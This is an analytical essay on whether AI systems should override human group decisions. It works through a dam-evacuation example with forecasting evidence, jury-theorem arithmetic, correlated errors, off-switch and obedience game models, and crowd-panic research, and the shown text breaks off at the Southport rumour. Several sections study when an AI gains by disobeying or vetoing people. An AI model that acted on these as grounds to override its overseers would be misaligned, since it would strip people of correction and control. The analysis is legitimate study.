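# Whether AI systems should override human instinct and judgement to correct errors in collective decisions

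## What it means for an AI to override a group's judgement

An override means putting an AI's judgement into effect against the judgement of the people who would otherwise decide. Courts, councils, juries and electorates make decisions that bind even people who disagree, and some of those decisions are mistakes. As AI systems have grown better at forecasting and applying rules, some people have argued that a system that judges better than the group should have the last word. The idea appeals most in emergencies, when fear and rumour distort what people believe and there is little time to check.

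Suppose the eleven members of a town council must decide, at two in the morning after three days of rain, whether to evacuate the district below a dam. There is rioting in the town centre, and residents are telling one another that the dam wall has cracked and that looters hold the bridge. No council member has seen the dam. Their instinct is to get everyone out. The council also has an AI system that takes readings from the dam's gauges and simulates the water level until morning. Based on the simulation, it recommends that residents stay.

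### Advice, default, veto, replacement

How much an AI system's recommendation about an evacuation matters depends on the role the town has given the system. If the system only advises, the council can vote as it likes. If the recommendation is the default, it takes effect at a set time unless the council votes against it. If the system has a veto, no evacuation order goes out without its approval. If the system fully replaces the council in this decision, it issues the order and the council's vote has no force.

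Advice that the council is free to reject is not an override, however persuasive it is. A default is not an override either if an ordinary majority can set it aside in time, but it effectively becomes one if undoing it takes nine of the eleven members within five minutes. Full replacement overrides the council whenever the system and the council differ. A veto can stop an evacuation but cannot start one, so it overrides the council only when the council wants to leave and the system disagrees. In the example, a veto is enough to keep people in place because staying requires no order. The reverse case, in which a person sets aside an algorithm's recommendation, is a human override.

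A formal power to refuse may also have little effect in practice. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, discuss two common safeguards, mostly for military systems. A human "in the loop" must approve each step, while a human "on the loop" watches and can step in. They point out that neither safeguard ensures real control, since the person may not understand the system, may be too slow, or may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. A council that approves every recommendation without scrutiny has not been overridden, because it never formed a contrary judgement, but it may have stopped making its own decisions.

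### Instinct, bias and noise

Instinct here means a quick judgement whose steps the person could not list. It may be alarm set off by a rumour, or a skill built up over years of practice. Wood and Rebera defend the skilled kind. On their account, a person of good character and long experience sees what a situation calls for without working through rules, and notices things that a machine misses. For example, a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss the reasons not to shoot. They add that if people could write such abilities down as rules, engineers would probably have programmed them in already. This last argument is weak, because the opaque systems they have in mind also learn patterns that nobody wrote down, so a machine may still be able to learn a skill that can't be reduced to rules. Their defence also fits the council poorly, because this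 kind of skill grows through practice with feedback, and town councillors get no practice at dam failures.

Whatever its source, a judgement can go wrong through bias, which is error that leans in one direction across many judgements, or through noise, which is unwanted scatter between judgements that ought to be the same. Suppose that five council members each guess how far below the top of the dam the water will peak, and that the true figure turns out to be 60 centimetres. If they guess 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, they have all erred towards danger. Their average is 20, so the bias is 40 centimetres, and the scatter is small. If they guess 0, 30, 60, 90 and 120, the average is exactly right and all of the error is noise. Squaring each member's error and taking the mean gives a measure of total error, which always equals the bias squared plus the variance (the mean squared distance of the guesses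 from their own average):

- mostly bias: 40² + 200 = 1,800
- only noise: 0² + 1,800 = 1,800

Individual members are equally inaccurate in both groups. Averaging their guesses removes all the error from the noisy group but leaves the biased group 40 centimetres out. So noise is easy to correct without AI. Rumour is harder to correct because it shifts everyone's guesses in the same direction.

Machines have an advantage over people on noise, the scatter in their judgements. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's answers to difficult legal questions with those of language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. It reports that the human answers scattered far more widely than the models' answers, which bunched tightly and often lay within the human range. On nineteen questions the models leaned reliably to one side of the human answers, though the lean was extreme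 on only four. But low scatter does not reduce bias, since a gauge that always reads 40 centimetres too high is consistent and still wrong.

Consulting several AI systems is less helpful than consulting the same number of independent advisers, because the systems tend to make correlated errors, which members of a group share when they rely on the same source or copy one another. If five systems all tell a council "stay", the council has fewer than five independent opinions. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this in ten "LLM judges", which are language models that grade the outputs of other models. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. The usual formula for the effective number of independent opinions, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), then gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5, as they report. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate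 models, including models from different companies.

Some of the scatter in a group's judgements is also worth keeping. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, argues that differences in how people see a situation work as distributed error detection. One person notices a danger to safety where another notices a threat to civil rights, and no single perspective reveals both. This is a theory supported by philosophical argument, but it points to an assumption in the definition of noise, that the judgements should have been the same. Two councillors who give different water levels disagree about one number. But if one is thinking about the water and the other about residents who cannot walk, averaging their votes may discard information the council needed.

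### Error by what standard?

An error of fact is a mistake about the present, such as whether a dam wall has cracked, and an engineer can check it by inspecting the wall. An error of prediction is a mistake about the future, such as how likely the dam is to fail before morning. One night's outcome cannot settle whether the forecast was right, because a dam with a 2 per cent chance of failing does sometimes fail. Only comparing a long run of forecasts with their outcomes can show whether events given a 2 per cent chance happen about twice in a hundred times. People can also disagree about values, such as how much danger a council may impose on frail people by evacuating them to spare others a small risk of drowning. An AI system's recommendation to stay depends on a judgement about that trade-off as well as a forecast, because the system's designers had to give some weight to each kind of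 harm.

Calling the council's choice an error requires a standard independent of the AI. If the council is wrong whenever it disagrees with the AI, then the AI judges better by definition, and the claim that it judges better is empty. Facts can be checked by inspection and predictions against recorded outcomes.

In law, a dispute about whether a decision was wrong quickly becomes a dispute about the standard for judging it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model and sympathy did not, whereas sympathy did sway the judges. Someone who thinks that judges should apply rules strictly (a formalist, in the terms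 that Posner uses in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*) will count this against the judges. In a passage that the US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, Posner and Saran instead suggest that human judges' ability to depart from a rule that would produce a bad result is a strength. They also reason that GPT-4o must be the worse judge because it decided much as law students did. That inference treats the professional judges' decisions as the standard, which is no more neutral than treating GPT-4o's decisions as the standard.

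For some disagreements of value there may be no standard. In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) sets out the philosopher Ruth Chang's argument about options that are good in different ways. His example is a choice between music and accountancy, but the argument also applies to the dam. Suppose that after full discussion neither evacuating nor staying seems better. If the two were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it the better option. But adding one more bus would improve the evacuation plan, and the plan may still not seem better than staying. If so, the two options were not equal. Chang calls such options "on a par", and Kozlovski concludes that in these cases people have to commit themselves to what they will stand for, since there is no right answer for an AI to find.

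A critic can explain the extra bus differently, by arguing that one option may really be better and people cannot tell which. A machine might in principle identify the better option. But we would need some test other than the machine's own output to confirm that it had, and there is no agreed test for weighing one person's safety against another's.

### How well machines forecast and judge

Researchers were comparing experts with formulas long before modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained professionals' forecasts with those of simple formulas, on matters such as who would do well in training or break parole. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all of them. In a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 such studies, William Grove and colleagues found mechanical methods about 10 per cent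 more accurate on average. These methods were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies, and the experts in 6 to 16 per cent. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues also found a small but reliable advantage for statistical methods in 2006. Meehl also described the standard exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

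Each of those formulas did one job, using data suited to it. Language models can be used on almost any question, and in 2026 they caught up with strong human forecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Cup is an open contest in which hundreds of entrants predict things such as the price of oil or the spread of an outbreak. The entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions run for about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results.

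Stricter comparisons suggest that AI systems and the best human forecasters are nearly equal. The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human figures come from a single round in 2024, so improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human result. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, but the Institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats. On questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current market price, which a council making a decision would not have. Dominus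 (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, calculates that no forecaster on the benchmark, human or AI, has demonstrably beaten that price.

Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid the problem of old human data, because a team of ten professional forecasters answers the same questions as the bots in the same season, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. In the head-to-head score, zero means the two teams performed equally and a negative number means the humans did better. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026 (95 per cent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, a gap far too small to count as a human lead. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

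If an AI only matches the best human forecasters, that still matters to the argument about overriding, because the town cannot call on superforecasters. Hindustan Times reports that their work costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one AI service takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. The town would otherwise rely on its eleven frightened councillors, and the AI would probably beat them on ordinary forecasting questions.

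It is much less certain that the AI would beat them on this question. The council needs two conditional forecasts, one of the harm if people leave and one of the harm if they stay. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on such "if" questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on plain ones. It adds that experts still thought AIs were weaker than top superforecasters. Questions about what a decision would itself cause have barely been studied.

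Rising water may also be a bad case because more capable language models can be worse at forecasting accelerating growth. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models to forecast quantities that grow faster and faster until something breaks the trend. The models had to give a range of possible values, and the scoring penalised errors anywhere in that range. In simulated epidemics, the more capable models did worse (a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and forecast quality), but they did better when growth was linear and ended in the same kind of crash (+0.61). On historical US measles data, the correlation fell from +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead to −0.41 for forecasts twenty weeks ahead. The more capable models spotted the growth but extended it too far, which raised their worst-case estimates. Scoring on a yes-or-no question, as most forecasting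 benchmarks do, hid the problem. Telling the models what the numbers represented fixed the problem for COVID-19 but did not help with hyperinflation.

Merrill and colleagues did not test reservoirs, and a purpose-built dam simulation is a different tool from a language model. Newer models may also do better than the ones they tested. But a reservoir that fills ever faster until a spillway opens follows the same pattern that the models got wrong. The same mistake here would overstate the danger and so favour a needless evacuation.

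The council also cannot judge the answer by the quality of its explanation. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, compared people's ratings of how thoroughly a model reasoned with whether its predictions matched the court's rulings. Across 60 ratings, the correlation was 0.08, effectively zero.

### The argument in four premises

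The case for letting the system keep the district in place against the council's vote needs all of the following:

1. People deciding together err in the way claimed: here, fear and rumour make the council overrate the danger from the dam.
2. The AI errs less in the same case.
3. No milder remedy would do, such as giving the council the forecast, having the members write down their estimates before they talk, or sending someone to look at the wall.
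4. Judging better gives a right to decide.

People easily mistake evidence for one premise for evidence for another. A long list of human biases supports the first premise but doesn't show that the machine does better. The tournaments bear on the second, but they measure accuracy over all questions, whereas an override happens only when the council has seen the recommendation and rejected it. Those cases are not a random sample. They include nights when the council has panicked, but also nights when a member has just spoken to the engineer at the dam and knows about a jammed gate that no gauge records. The system could therefore be the more accurate of the two over the year but the less accurate on the nights when it overrides the council.

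The fourth premise differs from the others because no measurement of accuracy could establish it. An AI could judge more accurately than a group and still have no right to override it, just as knowing the road better than the driver does not give a passenger the right to take the wheel.

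## How much better an AI must be before overriding pays

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an override improves decisions only when the AI is right in more than half of its disagreements with the council. We can calculate how often it is right using a simplified version of the dam example. At the start, the dam is as likely to fail before morning as to hold. The councillors and the AI are each as accurate when the dam will fail as when it will hold. The AI's errors are independent of the council's, so the AI is no more or less likely to be wrong when the council is wrong. None of these assumptions is realistic, and the later steps relax them.

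### One councillor, then eleven

Suppose one councillor is right 70 per cent of the time and the AI 85 per cent. The AI is right and the councillor wrong on 0.85 × 0.30 = 25.5 per cent of nights. The reverse happens on 0.15 × 0.70 = 10.5 per cent. They therefore disagree on 36 per cent of nights, and the AI is right on 25.5 / 36, or about 71 per cent, of those.

If eleven such councillors vote and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time. The AI is right and the council wrong on 0.85 × 0.078 = 6.6 per cent of nights, and the reverse happens on 0.15 × 0.922 = 13.8 per cent. When the two disagree, the AI is right only about 32 per cent of the time. So an AI that judges better than each member would still make the town's decisions worse by overriding the council.

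Using odds gives the same answer more quickly. An accuracy of 85 per cent is odds of about 5.7 to 1, and the council's 92 per cent is about 11.8 to 1. Dividing the AI's odds by the council's gives 0.48 to 1, or a 32 per cent chance that the AI is right when the two disagree. With independent errors and equal stakes, overriding is worthwhile only if the AI is more accurate than the group's decision, here 92 per cent. To be right in nine disagreements out of ten, the AI would need an accuracy of about 99 per cent.

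The size of the majority also matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority is right as 1 / (1 + (q/p)^d), where p is each member's chance of being right, q is the chance of being wrong and d is the winning margin. If each member is right 70 per cent of the time, a 6–5 majority is also right 70 per cent of the time, because ten votes cancel out. A 7–4 majority is right 93 per cent of the time and an 11–0 majority more than 99.9 per cent.

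On this scale the AI's opinion counts for about as much as two extra councillors. The town would do best to let the AI reverse 6–5 votes but not wider majorities, which amounts to giving it two votes. Votes of 6–5 would occur on about 19 per cent of nights. With this rule the town would decide correctly 95 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the council alone and 85 per cent for the AI alone.

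### What happens when councillors share an error

A theorem that the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published in 1785 explains why the eleven councillors do so well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), if voters are all equally likely to be right, are each right more than half the time, and make independent errors, then the chance that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. But if each of the eleven were right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority would be right only about 25 per cent of the time.

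Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A secret ballot stops councillors from copying one another's votes, but they may still have heard the same witness or the same rumour. If all eleven follow one rumour, they are all right or all wrong together. Their 11–0 vote, which would be overwhelming evidence from independent members, is then no stronger evidence than one member's vote, and the AI is right in 71 per cent of disagreements instead of 32.

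A much weaker correlation is enough to erase the council's lead. The formula for the effective number of independent opinions, which Hossain and colleagues applied to AI judges, gives a rough estimate. If the correlation between members' errors is 0.1, eleven councillors count as 5.5 independent ones, and a majority vote of five is right 84 per cent of the time. At 0.3 they count as fewer than three, and a majority vote of three is right 78 per cent of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), citing earlier work, puts typical correlations between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. If the councillors resemble those forecasters, the AI at 85 per cent is already level with them or ahead, even before any panic. Evidence from real emergencies is needed to show whether disorder raises the correlation.

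Adding voters does not solve the problem. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that when errors correlate, the majority's error rate stops falling at some level above zero, however large the committee. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced Condorcet's independence assumption with a weaker one and proved a more modest theorem, that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

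The Encyclopedia also describes a tension between Condorcet's two conditions. Errors may become independent once we hold their shared causes fixed, for instance by looking only at nights with a particular rumour. But on some of those nights the rumour is false, and then members are wrong more often than right.

Suppose that four nights in five are clear, and each councillor is right 80 per cent of the time on those nights. On the fifth, a false rumour is going round and each is right only 30 per cent of the time. Their average accuracy is still 70 per cent. The majority is right on 99 per cent of clear nights but only 8 per cent of rumour nights, or 81 per cent overall. Replacing the council with an AI that is right 85 per cent of the time on both kinds of night would raise accuracy by four points. But when the two disagree, the AI is right only 6 per cent of the time on clear nights, compared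 with 98 per cent on rumour nights. If the town could tell the two kinds of night apart and let the AI override only on rumour nights, it would decide correctly 96 per cent of the time.

Most of the possible benefit therefore depends on knowing when to override, and that has proved difficult. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared committees of three human raters with AI models on 3,957 items, such as spotting unsafe plans or deceptive behaviour by an AI. The committees were right 62.5 per cent of the time and one of the models, Sonnet, 65.3 per cent. Only the committee was right on 12.7 per cent of items and only Sonnet on 15.5 per cent, so someone who always knew which to trust would have scored 78 per cent. The researchers then tried 260 combinations of models, confidence measures and human answers, with rules for choosing between the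 human answer and the AI's. Even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 percentage points worse, on average, than always using whichever of the two was more accurate overall. The town would need the same kind of rule to decide when to override its councillors in a flood, and it would have far fewer past cases from which to build one, although councillors in a flood face a very different task from paid raters assessing AI behaviour.

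### What happens when the AI shares the error too

An AI can also make the same mistakes as the people it might override. Language models learn from human writing, which contains human misconceptions, and on the night an AI might read the same false messages as the residents. In Shi and colleagues' tests, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models. The overlap varies with the task. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and AI models on detecting synthetic legal evidence and found correlations of only 0.26 to 0.34 between humans and individual models in which images they judged correctly.

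If the AI's errors have a correlation of 0.41 with those of the council that follows one rumour and is right 70 per cent of the time, the two disagree on 23 per cent of nights instead of 36. When they disagree, the AI is right 83 per cent of the time instead of 71, because many of its errors now fall on nights when the council is wrong too. Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for following whichever side is more accurate. If that is an independent council that is right 92 per cent of the time, the same correlation means the AI is right in about 22 per cent of disagreements instead of 32.

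When the council and the AI agree, they are wrong 14 per cent of the time with this correlation, compared with 7 per cent if their errors were independent. The AI now fails to object on many of the nights when the council most needs correcting, and its agreement makes a false rumour look confirmed. The calculation also assumes that the AI's accuracy stays at 85 per cent. If the town measured that figure on ordinary nights, it may be far too high for nights when a rumour misleads both.

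Adding more AI systems does not reliably help. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of questions, but models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. Using better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern as Hossain and colleagues, with errors overlapping more among the more accurate models.

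People can still benefit from an AI that shares some of their errors, but they need to know more about it first. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied a decision maker who combines her own forecast with an AI's without knowing exactly how good the AI is. She can be sure of gaining only if γ < δ × v, where γ is the largest overlap in errors she considers possible, δ is the weakest link she considers possible between the AI's forecast and the truth, and v is the share of variation in her own forecasts that is noise. Any guaranteed link to the truth is enough if the errors do not overlap, but if they do, the AI's forecasts must be more closely linked to the truth or her own must be noisier. On real forecasting benchmarks, Byun and Wilder found that human and language-model errors did overlap, and that instructing the models to look for what others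 had missed reduced the overlap but did not consistently remove it.

A town could measure the overlap before giving an AI any power. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that hospitals do this on their own cases before adopting a language model. But a hospital has thousands of cases, while a town may never have had a dam failure and would then have to rely on drills and records from elsewhere.

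### Unequal stakes

So far both mistakes have counted equally, but drowning is much worse than a wasted night in a school hall. Suppose that wrongly staying does 20 times as much harm as wrongly evacuating. If the chance of failure is f, the expected harm is 20f from staying and 1 − f from evacuating. Evacuating is better when 20f is greater than 1 − f, which is when f exceeds 1 in 21, or about 4.8 per cent. Byun and Wilder use a general form of this rule, which is to act if the probability of success exceeds the cost of acting as a fraction of the benefit.

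Suppose the council follows a rumour and votes to leave, but the AI predicts that the dam will hold. The AI has a 71 per cent chance of being right, so the dam still has a 29 per cent chance of failing, which is six times the threshold. The AI therefore should not block the evacuation, even though it is probably right. The table shows how accurate the AI would have to be to justify blocking it.

| Who votes to evacuate | Chance that the vote is right | Chance that an 85% AI is right against it | AI accuracy needed to block |
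|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven members following one rumour | 70% | 71% | 97.9% |
| Eleven independent members, margin unknown | 92% | 32% | 99.6% |
| Independent members, 6–5 | 70% | 71% | 97.9% |
| Independent members, 11–0 | 99.99% | 0.05% | 99.9996% |

The same stakes favour the AI if the positions are reversed. Suppose the AI predicts failure and eleven independent councillors vote to stay. The AI is probably wrong, but the chance of failure is still 32 per cent, so people should leave. On these numbers, the town would do better to let the AI start an evacuation than to let it veto one.

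These results depend heavily on the assumption that failure and safety were equally likely at the start, which would be very unusual for a dam. Suppose the chance of failure is only 2 per cent before anyone gives an opinion. If an independent council then votes to leave and the AI predicts that the dam will hold, the chance of failure is 4.1 per cent, just below the threshold, and the AI would be right to block the evacuation. If the starting chance is 3 per cent, the result is 6.0 per cent and blocking is a mistake. When the council is following one rumour, blocking is right unless the starting chance is above about 11 per cent. Whether a veto is justified can therefore depend on the starting chance, which the council cannot learn from the vote or the AI's yes-or-no prediction. If the AI reported a probability, the council could compare it with its own threshold, and the judgement that drowning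 is 20 times worse would stay with the council.

### When a machine gains by deferring

All of this assumes that the AI knows what the town wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is unsure what a human wants. The robot's only goal is to benefit her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Acting gives her some benefit U, which may be negative, and switching off gives her zero. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. Acting at once corresponds to an override because it bypasses her.

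If the human always chooses what is best for her, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than acting. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action's value to her could be either positive or negative. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) gives an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, and the average value is then 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is still better when Rob is more confident that the booking is good for Alice, but by less. If the range is −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

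People do not always choose what is best for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve, they prove that waiting is better than the alternatives exactly when

σ² × E[π′] > |μ| × Pr(C).

On the left, σ² measures how unsure the robot is, and E[π′] measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow the action rises as the action gets better for her. On the right, |μ| is how much better the robot expects its preferred choice to be than the alternative, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human will reverse that choice. If she presses the switch at random, E[π′] is zero and the robot gains nothing by waiting. It would also gain nothing by waiting for a council that would vote to evacuate whatever the facts. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of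 the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and criticised the original's assumptions about both as unrealistic.

Neth points out that the robot may also misread the human. In the second hotel example, asking is only half a point better than booking. If Rob mistakes "yes" for "no", or the reverse, more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, booking without asking becomes better. A show of hands at two in the morning misrepresents what people want much more often than that. Neth adds that some machines, such as those designed to give extra weight to the worst case, would sometimes avoid learning people's preferences.

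The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant, whereas in the dam example the AI has the gauge readings. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side see only part of the situation. They prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can safely decide alone, provided that both want the same thing and the human is perfectly rational. They also prove that if one side can pass on everything it has seen, the other can decide. The council could therefore decide if the AI can convey all its readings, and the AI could decide if the council can tell it about the jammed gate and the residents who cannot walk.

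When a person and an AI can't tell each other everything they know, the best policy may be for the AI to act alone in some cases and ask in others. In Garber and colleagues' example, an AI helps someone delete files on a computer that runs either an old or a new operating system. Only the user knows which system it is, and only the AI knows which one the deletion code fits. Code for the old system does little harm if run on the new one, but code for the new system crashes a computer running the old one. If the AI always asks before running the code, the average payoff is 1. If it asks only when the code is for the new system, the average rises to 1.75.

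Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a case in which a human operator could stop a robot from causing an accident but doesn't. A warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket is giving way, so fetching an item would bring down the stack, at a loss of 840. With a sound bracket, the job would be worth 430. The operator cannot see the bracket and puts the chance of danger at 30 per cent, so she expects a gain of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking reduces the payoff by 100 and would change nothing, so the robot does not ask and the stack falls. If the two had agreed beforehand that the robot would ask only when it had found a hazard, she would know to stop it when it asked. A trusted warning would then prevent the accident without the robot overruling her, which counts against the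 premise that no remedy milder than overriding would work.

### Disobeying an imperfect order

In the off-switch game, the human has only one chance to respond. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that receives a series of orders. The human gives weights to certain features of each outcome, such as speed or safety, but the robot does not know these weights. She usually orders what suits her but sometimes makes mistakes, more often when little is at stake. The robot infers her weights from her orders and chooses whether to obey.

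The "autonomy advantage" is the extra benefit a robot produces compared with always obeying. For the best possible robot, this advantage is never negative, and such a robot always obeys only if the human never makes mistakes. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, though it also takes longer to learn what she wants. If we accept the assumptions, this proves that always obeying imperfect people gives up some benefit.

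The result can reverse if the robot's model of her values is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out some of the features that mattered to the human. These robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features still did better than obedient ones. In the dam example, an AI's model might cover drowning, looting and the cost of transport but leave out how frightened parents feel when separated from their children. The AI could then treat the council's vote to evacuate as a mistake to correct, when the vote reflected a value missing from its model.

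As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey its first several orders (ten in their simulations) and check, for each one, whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were its only evidence of what the human values. A robot with a good model would nearly always choose the same action. If its choices often differ from the orders, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. A town that faces one dam failure in a generation has too few real emergencies to run this test. Milli and colleagues also treat human error as noise, whereas a false rumour is a bias. An AI that saw many orders shaped by the same rumour could mistake the fear behind them for what people value.

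### Groups with different aims

The models above have one human with one set of preferences. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the off-switch idea to games with several players, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends it to repeated decisions. A council is harder to model because its members may want different things. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) allows for a human who cannot rank two options, perhaps because she has several sets of preferences in mind. A divided council is in much the same position, even if every member has a firm opinion.

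*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) models a robot that serves many people and tries to maximise the sum of their benefits. This gives people a reason to mislead it, because a councillor who exaggerates how much an evacuation would hurt her district gets more weight in the decision. Gibbard's theorem, a result in voting theory, implies that any rule for choosing among three or more outcomes can reward such misreporting, unless one person dictates the result. A simple majority vote between leaving and staying avoids the problem, but the problem returns if the AI has to learn how strongly people feel or choose among several evacuation plans.

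In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) found a partial solution. If people must first earn enough of their own benefit through work, they lose too much by lying about their preferences, and the robot can learn what they want by watching them. Councillors voting on other people's homes face no such loss if they exaggerate. Even if everyone reports honestly, adding up their benefits is a choice about fairness, because a large gain for many residents can outweigh a grave loss for a few.

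## How people reason and act in emergencies and disorder

If eleven councillors share a false belief, they are no more reliable than one, so the case for overriding them depends heavily on whether fear leads people to make the same mistakes. There are good reasons to expect this in a frightened town, but most research on disasters has found that people behave better than the popular image of panic suggests and often underreact to danger.

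### Why judgement might fail

The idea that crowds cannot think goes back at least to the French writer Gustave Le Bon, who argued in *The Crowd* (1895) that people are less intelligent and more emotional in a crowd than alone. He relied more on anecdote than measurement. *Everyone for themselves?* (Drury, Cocking and Reicher, 2009) describes how later writers developed his idea into a theory of "mass panic". The theory predicts that a crowd in danger will exaggerate the threat, that fear will spread like an infection, and that instinct will overcome ordinary manners, so that people fight one another to get out. This is a critics' summary, since Drury, Cocking and Reicher are psychologists who reject the theory.

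Experiments on stress give the idea better support. In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that people notice fewer cues as they become more agitated. At first this helps them ignore distractions, but eventually they miss things that matter. In 1987 Giora Keinan gave students multiple-choice problems and led some of them to expect electric shocks. Those students more often answered before looking at all the options. A councillor at two in the morning might likewise settle on evacuation before anyone has mentioned the gauges. But haste could just as easily lead her to settle on staying. Keinan's students also worked alone, so his experiment is weak evidence about groups.

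Shared error can also arise without stress. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein start from the fact that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. When someone voices an alarm, others find the danger easier to imagine and repeat the alarm, which makes it seem more plausible still. Some people repeat it because they take other people's belief as evidence, while others hide their doubts to avoid disapproval. One example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built on a chemical dump, where Kuran and Sunstein argue that public alarm far exceeded the evidence of harm. Their wish to protect regulators from such surges in public demand resembles the case for letting AI override human judgement.

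Even calm and sensible people can start a cascade. Suppose residents decide one after another whether the dam is failing. Each has a private clue that is right 70 per cent of the time, and each can see what earlier residents decided but not their clues. If the first two both pack their cars, the third should do the same even if her own clue indicates that the dam is sound, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her reasons in the same way, so later clues have no effect. If residents follow their own clue whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, the town ends up wrong with probability 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16 per cent, however many people live there. If several hundred residents pooled their clues instead, they would almost never be wrong.

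This kind of cascade is also easy to break because it depends on only two clues, which together are right about 84 per cent of the time. If the town publishes a forecast from an AI that is right 85 per cent of the time, and the forecast contradicts the crowd, it roughly cancels those two clues and residents go back to using their own clues. In this model, publishing the forecast corrects the problem without overriding anyone. But real residents may distrust the forecast, and those who hid their doubts to fit in may keep hiding them.

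### The Southport rumour

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, social media accounts falsely claimed that he was a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat, and gave him an invented name. He was British and born in Cardiff. The next evening a crowd attacked a mosque in Southport and the police guarding it. Riots then spread to other towns, and in Rotherham a crowd tried to set fire to a hotel that housed asylum seekers.

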